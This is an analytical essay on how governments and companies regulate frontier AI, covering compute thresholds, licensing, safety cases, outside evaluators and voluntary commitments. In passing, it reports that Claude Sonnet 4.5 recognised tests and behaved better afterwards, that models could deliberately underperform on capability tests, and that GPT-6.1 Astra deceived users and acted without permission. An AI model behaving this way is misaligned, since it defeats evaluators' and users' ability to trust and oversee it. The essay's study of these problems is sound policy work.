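The EU has made its compute threshold easy to change. The Commission can update it by a delegated act, which does not need full approval from the European Parliament (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, 2025). But the Act does not include a formula for updating it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly.

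### Capable models below the line

A law can also miss capable models, which is a more serious failure for safety. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Its successor, o3-mini, appeared within months and matched the full-size o1 in both subjects.

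These models owe much of their ability to the later stages of training. They also improve when they use more computing power to answer a question, which training compute does not include. A model below the threshold might therefore perform like one above it if someone is willing to pay for enough thinking time. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make training-compute thresholds unworkable. The gains have limits, though. A model as old as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times as much compute per question. Counting this compute as well would not be simple, because the total would then depend on what each user does with the model.

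The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, because OpenAI put more of its effort into the later stages of training. OpenAI has not published either figure, and Epoch expected training compute to grow again with later models. If Epoch is right, a law that ranked models by training compute would have placed GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, even though GPT-5 was more capable.

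Hooker gives a longer record of small models catching up. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Cohere's Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. These comparisons show that better data and methods can make up for a lot of size. They are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because the number of parameters is only one part of the compute calculation. A small model trained on a lot of text can use as much compute as a large one trained on little.

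Developers could also exploit the gap. One method is distillation, in which a large "teacher" model produces the training material for a smaller "student". The law firm Fenwick, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes how a student could nearly match its teacher's performance while staying under 10^25 FLOP. Fenwick adds that this may fail in the EU because officials there can classify a model by its benchmark results. The American order had a different loophole. Its lower threshold for biology applied only to models trained mainly on biological data, and Hooker points out that a developer could have avoided it by keeping such data just under half of the total.

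The biology threshold also had the opposite problem. The model xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, but Hooker saw no sign that it was clearly riskier than earlier models.

Finally, regulators mostly have to rely on the number the developer reports. Cloud companies could verify it, as Heim and Koessler point out, but Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to do so. A company that trains models in its own data centres also has no cloud provider to check its number.

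### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept many of these criticisms but think they apply to using compute thresholds for the wrong purpose. In their view, a developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. If the tests find nothing worrying, the developer should be able to drop any precautions it took just because the model was large.

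Other areas of law also use thresholds to decide who must assess risks. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, although a platform with 44 million may be no safer.

This is a good answer to the complaint that many large models are harmless, since a harmless model caught by the filter would face only some paperwork and a round of tests. It also deals with Hooker's example of two models that used the same compute, only one of which had safety training. The filter would select both for evaluation, which would distinguish them.

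Using a compute filter to decide which models get tested does not deal with o1-mini, because a model that falls below the filter is never tested. Heim and Koessler expected compute to become a worse guide gradually, and wanted regulators to add other measures as it did. Reasoning models appeared within months of their paper, so those measures were needed sooner than they had expected. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes the foresight that regulators stand to lose. While progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, they could see which companies were scaling up and roughly predict what the next model would be able to do.

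The defence also rules out using compute for the strictest measures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a compute figure should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. A licensing law that banned all training above 10^26 FLOP without permission would break that rule, unless the authority based each permission on further evidence.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

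*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) suggests judging any threshold by when it can be determined, how easily it can be measured, and whether outsiders can verify it. California's governor requested the report after vetoing SB 1047, and Cuéllar co-led it. The table compares the main options on timing, measurement and how a developer might avoid them.

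| Trigger | When it is known | Ease of measurement | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Fairly easy once the law says what counts | Distil a larger model, or rely on compute at use |
| Dangerous capabilities | During or after training | Hard; experts disagree about the tests | Test little, or not at all |
| Designation by a regulator | Usually after release | Needs expert judgement in each case | Hard, though a developer can contest the decision |
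| Spending on AI research | From the year's budget | Moderate; accountants must separate AI research from other work | Split the work between companies |
| Revenue | From last year's accounts | Easy | Delay selling products |

**Capability thresholds** come closest to what people worry about. A law might, for example, cover any model that can take over a simulated corporate network without help. But it couldn't require a developer to test a model for that ability until the model was already known to have it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also see a perverse incentive, since developers could avoid regulation by not looking hard for dangerous abilities. Governments currently depend on developers for much of what they know about the risks.

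The tests themselves are another weakness. Written exams can overstate a danger, as they may have done in biology, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* adds that no evaluation covers dangers nobody has thought of. These are good reasons not to use capability as the first criterion. They are weaker reasons not to use it as the second, after a filter based on something else has required the developer to run the tests.

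**Designation** lets officials act on what they learn about a model. In the EU, a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a model that the compute threshold misses. The Commission may then consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, including the number of parameters, the amount of data, the cost and energy of training, benchmark results, and whether the model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A model like o1-mini could fall under the rules this way. But the process takes time, and much of the evidence on use exists only after release. It also requires officials who understand the models well enough to defend their decision.

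ARI claimed in August 2026 that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on the basis of "unspecified criteria". ARI campaigns for AI regulation, so this is a partisan description. If it is accurate, American developers faced something close to designation without published criteria like those in Annex XIII, and could not have known in advance whether a model would be stopped.

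### Covering companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid much of this by applying the law to companies rather than models. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure as an example, and a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

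Their practical argument is that companies change more slowly than models. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and a legislator without technical training can follow those firms' budgets more easily than the latest training methods. Rules that cover a company would apply whether its next breakthrough came from a huge training run or from hundreds of small models working together.

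They also argue that some of the worst risks come from how a company operates rather than from any one model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it. It might fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent this. They compare AI developers with banks. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, whereas a medicine usually stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. American law therefore regulates banks largely as institutions and approves medicines one at a time.

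The Hugging Face break-in supports this argument, because the failures were in how OpenAI isolated and monitored its tests. A rule that applied to OpenAI as a company could have covered those practices regardless of how much compute was used to train the models. A rule triggered by a model can also cover them, but only if the model meets the threshold and the law includes unreleased models.

Bommasani and colleagues are more sceptical of company-level tests. They warn that headcount and similar measures could miss small developers with influential models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek. Such measures could also cover large companies from other industries that are only experimenting with AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would exclude those large companies because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI. But it would still miss a company that trained a model as capable as the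 leaders' for a few hundred million dollars, in the year when regulators most needed to know about it.

California's SB 53 combines the two approaches, using compute to identify the models it covers and revenue to identify the companies with the most duties. This is easy to administer, but the fuller duties apply only to companies that exceed both thresholds, so a company can avoid them by training efficiently or by earning little. A legislature more worried about missing a dangerous model could instead cover any developer that exceeds either a compute or a spending threshold, and let a regulator add the occasional company that exceeds neither.

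## What did the 2023 proposals ask of frontier developers?

The most detailed proposal from 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.), set out three building blocks: a process for writing safety standards, ways for a regulator to see what companies are building, and ways to make companies comply. It also suggested a first set of standards. Others that year called more directly for licences, under which a company would need permission to release a powerful model, or perhaps even to train one.

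### The three building blocks

Few safety standards existed for frontier models in 2023, so Anderljung and his co-authors wanted to build standards from what companies were already doing. Developers would try out safety practices with academics and civil society groups. The practices that worked would become national and international standards, and legislators could later make them compulsory. Governments could help by paying for research into testing and by requiring that any AI they buy for sensitive purposes be tested.

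A regulator also needs to know which models companies are building, and how. Companies could register their models and report on them, at first voluntarily and later by law. The regulator or outside auditors could inspect companies, and the law could protect employees who report dangers. Thieves and hostile governments would want these reports, so under the proposal, the regulator would collect only what it clearly needs and show it to few officials.

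Protecting employees matters because a company's own reports may leave out warnings that its managers rejected. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, which carries a New York Times report. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company takes security reports seriously and has internal channels for safety concerns. But these employees had already raised the matter internally, which is a good argument for giving staff a way to report concerns outside the company.

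The options for compliance range from voluntary certification to licences. Anderljung and his co-authors thought voluntary schemes were useful for building expertise and institutions, but probably not enough for frontier models.

### What the first standards would require

Developers would first assess whether a model has or could have dangerous capabilities, and how reliably it does what its developer and users intend, which the co-authors call controllability. Because training can take months and developers often save copies of the model along the way, they could test a partly trained model instead of waiting until the end.

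A capability would count as dangerous only if the model made the risk significantly higher than it would be without the model. If anyone can easily find instructions for a weapon, a model that repeats them adds little risk. The 2025 laboratory trial of novices made this kind of comparison. The risk also depends on society's defences. For example, the same model poses less risk if companies that make DNA to order screen out dangerous sequences.

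The developer would also bring in outsiders to check its work. These outsiders would need experience in drawing out models' capabilities, enough access to test the system under realistic conditions, and enough money and time. The results would determine whether and how the developer releases the model. It might release the model freely or hold it back, but in many cases it would first add safeguards, such as further training to refuse dangerous requests. After release, it would repeat the assessment and update the safeguards whenever someone discovers something important about what the model can do.

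For future models, the co-authors expected stricter standards, such as assessing risk before training and avoiding large jumps in capability between generations.

In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed that leading laboratories should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before release, and 94% wanted risk assessments before training. But people who agree on testing may still disagree about who decides what to do if the result is bad.

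### One model under five kinds of rule

Suppose a developer has almost finished a new model. In tests, the model gives people with little training far more help growing a dangerous virus than a search engine does. The developer believes it can make the model safe enough to release by training it to refuse such requests, but some of its staff disagree. The table shows what would happen under each kind of rule, from the least strict to the strictest.

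| Rule | What the government does | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Receives the developer's account of the biology result | The developer |
| Audit | Receives an outsider's findings on the tests and the refusals | The developer |
| Enforcement after a breach | Investigates afterwards and can penalise the developer | The developer, at the risk of a penalty |
| Licence to release | Examines the evidence first and can refuse permission | The regulator |
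| Licence to train | Checks security and planning before training starts | Depends on whether release needs its own licence |

If the rules require only disclosure, the developer can report the result, explain why it trusts the refusals, and release the model. Officials then know about the danger but cannot stop the release. If the developer never ran the biology test, the disclosure tells them nothing about the danger.

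An auditor could repeat the test and try to get around the refusals. If a simple change of wording defeats them, the government learns this from the auditor rather than the developer. It still cannot act on the finding unless a binding standard defines which results are unacceptable.

At the next level, a supervisory authority can punish a developer that breaks such a standard. *Frontier AI Regulation* takes many of its examples from finance, where authorities name offenders publicly, fine them and withdraw their licences. American law also lets the Securities and Exchange Commission bar people from running public companies. An AI regulator might also need the power to demand documents, visit sites and require reports of serious accidents. The weakness is that the authority penalises the developer only after the breach, and a fine does not undo the harm if criminals have already used the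 model to make the virus.

A licence to release works more like the approval of a medicine. The developer would have to show that it met the safety standards, and could not release the model until the regulator agreed. An official, rather than the developer's management, would settle the staff's disagreement over whether the refusals were good enough. The official could err by refusing the licence, which might keep a useful tool from vaccine researchers, or by granting it, which might put the virus within reach of more people.

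A licence to release doesn't help if someone steals the model before release, or if the company only uses it internally. These are the main reasons the co-authors give for considering a licence to train as well. Before the training run, the developer might have to show that it can protect the model from theft, keeps a register of safety incidents and has assessed the risks. In the imagined case, though, the regulator could not have used the biology result to refuse a training licence, because nobody had seen it yet. At best, tests on earlier models might have predicted it.

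Some countries already license dangerous research in this way. In the United States, experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone can test them. Most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens or toxins must register with the government, pass a security assessment and accept inspections. These rules are precedents for regulating research, which LeCun opposed in 2023. A licence to release a model would not have covered the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

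Anderljung and his co-authors considered licences justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests that large-scale harm is possible and other rules seem inadequate. They did not propose licensing the models of 2023.

### Who supported licensing in 2023

At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a new agency that would license work on AI above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke the safety rules. Later that month, Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a policy blueprint that proposed requiring licences for highly capable models and for the data centres used to develop and run them.

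Support also came from outside the companies. *Frontier AI Regulation* reports that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, wanted a licensing regime with security guarantees before release. The paper also cites two American polls in which 52% and 70% of respondents supported a regulator that approves certain AI systems in advance.

In September 2023 US senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law, which Congress did not pass. It would have required companies that developed advanced general-purpose models such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, to get a licence from an independent body. The framework was therefore "risk-based" in both senses, covering models by capability and by use. It was stricter than Anderljung and his co-authors' proposal because it would have applied to models already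 on the market.

*Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), a short paper by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers, appeared the month before the Bletchley summit. Its near-term recommendations are much the same as those of Anderljung and his co-authors: registration, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and access for evaluators before release. It recommends requiring a development licence only for exceptionally capable future systems, such as ones that could escape human control. But it asks governments to prepare for stronger measures than Anderljung's paper does, including halting development if a model shows worrying capabilities. It also asks companies to commit in advance to specific safety measures if they find specific capabilities, and to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

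These proposals differ less over the instruments than over when a government should start using the strictest ones.

### Could a licensing regime work?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that licensing would not work. Training a model of any given capability keeps getting cheaper. A regulator that begins with a few large companies would eventually have to monitor many people with ordinary resources, and one person who ignored the rules would be enough to make licensing fail. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences against harmful uses of AI.

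A licence could be worth having even if it only causes a delay. In the imagined case, refusing permission might keep the biology help from the public until other developers catch up. The delay would be useful only if someone used it, for example if DNA companies improved their screening. Anderljung and his co-authors support such defences as well. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that licences would not contain a capability permanently. They and others also worry that licences would protect established companies from competitors.

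Guha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and doubted that governments had the technical staff to carry them out. They also noted that the aims of regulation can conflict, since checking a system for bias, for example, may require personal data that privacy rules discourage companies from collecting. A similar conflict arises if the developer of the imagined model publishes its biology tests in detail, because other scientists can then check them, but the details might also help someone make the virus.

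*Frontier AI Regulation* concedes the point about staff and warns that officials who know less than the companies may end up serving the companies' interests. It recommends hiring experts, consulting many interest groups, rotating officials between roles, and making them wait before they take jobs in the industry. Britain's AISI has since shown that a government can employ people able to test the leading models. But AISI has not had to decide whether a company may sell a model, and that decision would bring far more pressure from the company. The aims would conflict even without a regulator, because the developer would then have to decide alone how much of the biology test to publish.

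The objection that the tests are immature is harder to answer. The co-authors wanted tests that different evaluators could apply consistently, depended little on personal judgement, and strongly indicated real danger. They acknowledged that the tests available in 2023 lacked many of these features. A regulator who relied on poor tests to decide licences would block some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

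Since then, models have also become better at recognising tests. Evaluators at Anthropic, AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, found this in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model showed it suspected a test about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models, and generally behaved unusually well afterwards. When researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this suspicion, the model misbehaved more in some cases.

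With those signals suppressed, the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic saw no sign of intent to deceive, so the finding does not mean the model was secretly dangerous. But Transformer also quotes the company as saying it could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were partly due to the model recognising the tests. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use.

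A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested affects tests of behaviour more than tests of capability. If a model takes over a simulated network, it has shown that it can, whether or not it knew the network was simulated. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model might have done badly on purpose. A licence based on good behaviour during tests would therefore be risky, but a regulator can also inspect things that don't depend on the model's behaviour, such as how well the company guards it against theft.

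### Safety cases and the return of the gate

A safety case brings these different kinds of evidence together. Anthropic uses AISI's definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A complete one could run to hundreds of pages and should let a reviewer check each step, though it would not prove mathematically that the system is safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) consider them useful for companies' own decisions and for government regulation. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still "nascent".

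The developer might argue that releasing the imagined model would not help a beginner make the virus because the model refuses such requests even under attack, monitoring catches users who get past the refusals, and nobody can steal a copy that lacks these safeguards. A reviewer could challenge each of these claims. If the model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, the evidence about refusals is weaker and the developer has to rely more on monitoring and security, which a list of test scores would not show.

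In September 2026 OpenAI proposed applying this kind of argument during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* states that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because AI becomes more complex with each new level of capability and so harder to analyse as rigorously as an aircraft or a nuclear reactor.

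The procedure has several steps, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- The training team writes the safety case, covering how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
- A member of another team writes a dissent that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
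- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each can veto the run.
- If nobody responds to a priority safety alert in time, the run stops automatically.

The guidelines also required developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set a threshold at which this recognition blocks further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines did not cover releasing models or using them inside the company. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before it reached customers, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

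These gates have had some effect in practice. In August OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold to gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In September it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had deceived users more than its predecessor and had gone ahead with tasks without asking permission.

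The September procedure resembles a licence to train in its timing, but everyone with a veto works for the company that wants to finish the model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) would extend the veto to the board and technical staff. He also wants a model's failed attempts to do something harmful to count as incidents. He considers the guidelines far better than existing practice, but not enough to establish that a sufficiently advanced system is safe.

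Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its safeguards. Thezvi was unsure whether the lawsuit had legal merit.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company follows its own procedures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, therefore committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training processes and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

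Anthropic put this into practice in October with METR, one of the two organisations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems, but not to customer data, legally privileged documents or details of the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may say publicly that it considers a redaction unjustified, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

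Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviews only the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with outside assessors on 9 October, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Independence is the most doubtful, because the companies choose who evaluates them. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish. The comparison with banking also has an important limit, because a bank supervisor works for an authority that can order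 the bank to change what it does, while METR can only report what it finds. Embedded evaluators are therefore auditors with unusually good access. In the imagined case, they would probably learn of the biology result and the staff's objections early, but the developer could still release the model.

Both companies also asked for binding rules. According to The Decoder, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) called for compulsory third-party tests and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, much as the US aviation regulator does with aircraft. In September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, by OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted legislation to cover risk assessments, audits and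 embedded evaluators, and to limit how fast companies use AI to build better AI.

On the day the press reported Amodei's legislative proposals, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to cross a set capability threshold. This is close to the "gates" that participants discussed at Bletchley. According to *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report on the Greek technology site InfoCom, OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the thresholds and what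 role governments would play.

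## Should governments legislate before they understand the technology?

The duties proposed in 2023 assume that officials know, or can soon find out, what a developer should have to do. Sunak doubted this. In his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), given at the Royal Society six days before the Bletchley summit, he argued that governments should learn to test the models before writing laws about them.

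### Sunak's case for testing first

Sunak said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. Some experts thought this would never happen, but he argued that leaders had to take such risks seriously because many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of them.

He said Britain should not rush to regulate, because it would always presume in favour of innovation and because nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

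He did not want to rely on the companies either. The only people testing the models were their developers, who did not always know what the models could become capable of and had an incentive to build the best ones fastest. He said governments should not leave them "marking their own homework", especially since only a government can properly assess a threat to national security. Britain had therefore put £100 million into a taskforce and would set up an AI Safety Institute to examine new models for risks ranging from bias to loss of control.

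This is a good argument because testing is useful whatever it finds. If the models turn out to be dangerous, the government has a better idea of what to require, and if they are harmless, it has spent some money on tests but has not burdened an industry for nothing. A premature law could also make people less safe if it named the wrong danger and companies assigned their best safety staff to it.

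Existing law still applied to AI while governments waited to pass new legislation. Gill Whitehead, who led online safety at Ofcom, the British communications regulator, said at the time of the summit that the Online Safety Act already covered many uses of generative AI. Ofcom could fine companies a share of their turnover, hold senior managers liable and disrupt services, as CSIS reported. She expected new legislation to fill gaps later.

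Some later events support Sunak's view. The compute thresholds of 2023 and 2024 missed small reasoning models, and written biology tests may have overstated how much models help novices.

### Did governments already know enough?

Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute replied to Sunak's speech the same day, in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts respond to PM Rishi Sunak speech* (2023). He called the idea that nobody understands AI "overly bleak", because researchers had spent years explaining how it works and mapping its social and ethical risks. He also thought Sunak had the order wrong, and that a government should first say which values a technology must respect, so that companies can design for them. If it waits to see what companies build, he argued, it can only try to limit the harm afterwards, without questioning the business models that caused it.

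His examples were discrimination law and the European Union's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which regulated automated data processing long before modern AI. Neither law depends on how a particular system works. An employer who rejects applicants because they are women breaks the law whether a manager or a neural network makes the choice.

Mittelstadt is convincing about harms like these, but less so about the dangers that worried Sunak most. Everyone already agrees that nobody should make a pandemic virus, but in 2023 officials did not know which precautions a developer should take to prevent that, or how an inspector could tell whether the precautions worked.

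Some duties require much less knowledge, though. A government does not need a theory of neural networks to make a company isolate its models during dangerous tests, report serious accidents and let inspectors in. Lionel Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who commented alongside Mittelstadt, was even more sceptical than Sunak about predicting long-term risks. But he wanted independent researchers to study the dangerous behaviour of self-driving taxis in San Francisco, and said that regulation might be needed if the companies would not share their data. Sunak thought a government needed to understand the technology before it could legislate, whereas in Tarassenko's example legislation could help it gain that understanding.

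### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can still change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to decide what to change. By the time they know enough, the technology has become part of the economy, and changing it is slow and expensive.

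The compute thresholds show what early rules get wrong, but legislating late also causes problems, as with copyright. Mittelstadt thought companies might have built frontier systems on violations of copyright and data protection law "at an unprecedented scale". A clear rule before training could have set out what developers were allowed to copy. Once the models are finished and millions of people use them, a regulator can't easily remove one author's book from them.

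Whether it is better to legislate too early or too late depends largely on which mistake is easier to correct, and Collingridge's dilemma does not settle that. A legislature can raise a threshold that proves too low, although this may take years, but nobody can recall a stolen model. This is a reason to act early on the gravest risks, even with poor knowledge, and to make the rules easy to revise. Collingridge recommended choosing policies that people could correct once they learned more.

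Sunak's policy of waiting was in one sense easy to correct, because Britain could legislate at any time. But until it did, the government had to rely on companies to keep their promises, including those to open their models to testing.

### What the British institute gained, and what it could not demand

The institute soon got access that no government had been given before. Seven leading laboratories committed to letting it test their next models before release, according to CSIS. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model came out in June 2024. That August, Anthropic and OpenAI also signed agreements giving the American AI Safety Institute access to their models before and after release (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). These agreements were not legally binding.

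AISI's later work on cyberattacks is the best evidence for Sunak's approach, because a government that had relied on the companies' own reports would have known much less.

But the institute could not compel companies to provide their models. The United States had joined the testing agreement at Bletchley, yet in September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American authorities considered them secure. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

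On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed the block, according to *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters story carried by The Business Times. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, had lobbied for the change. Asked how long the new arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that some British politicians were pressing for stricter regulation of American developers.

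In September 2026 Britain could only ask companies to hand over their models for testing. A law against selling untested models in Britain would have given companies a reason to agree, though a company might then have had to choose between the British market and a request from its own government. The law could not have made a company in San Francisco hand over a model that it chose not to sell in Britain.

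### How companies kept their promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test new models for dangerous capabilities, protect them from theft and publish reports on what the models could do. They said they intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

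Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether all 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, keeping the original wording. One indicator was whether the company had a programme to detect threats from insiders. A company scored a point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had met it.

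The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83% and Apple worst with 13%, although Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score zero in this study and still have kept its promise, because the researchers counted only public evidence. The companies had committed to publishing only some of this information, and they have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Some of the signatories hardly develop models at all, so they had little to protect. The study also can't show how much of the good behaviour was due to the commitments, since a company might have tested its models anyway. Still, Wang and colleagues show that, 17 months after the first signatures, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the companies had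 promised. The White House had not set up any way to check the rest.

Companies made more demanding commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies, three of them Chinese, agreed to set thresholds at which the risks from a model would become intolerable. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would meet these commitments. By late 2025 eight of the twenty, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

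*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published. The study was done for SaferAI, which assesses how AI companies manage risk. It used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company looks for risks, measures them, reduces them and decides who is responsible. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34%, Cohere's scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its peers would have scored only 54%.

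These scores are much lower than those for the White House commitments, mainly because Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues used the higher standard of industries that have managed deadly risks for decades. Stelling and colleagues admit that low scores may be natural in such a young field, that some of the scoring is subjective, and that they judged what the documents contain rather than what the companies do.

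The wording of the frameworks is more worrying than the scores. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say. Several measured their own risks relative to those of competitors, so they could all lower their standards together. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Commitments this vague are hard to break and hard for outsiders to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) recommends that outsiders check whether companies follow their frameworks, and reports that Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

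### The promises of 2026

Anthropic, whose framework scored highest, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for this change. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the most capable models will come from less careful ones. But Anthropic's competitors are close behind, so the exception could apply when a pause would matter most. The same argument supports a law, because a law could make all the companies it covers stop together.

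Companies have held back without being legally required to. In 2026, for example, OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. But when restraint is voluntary, the company decides how long it lasts.

On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and voluntary. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

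- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, and keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
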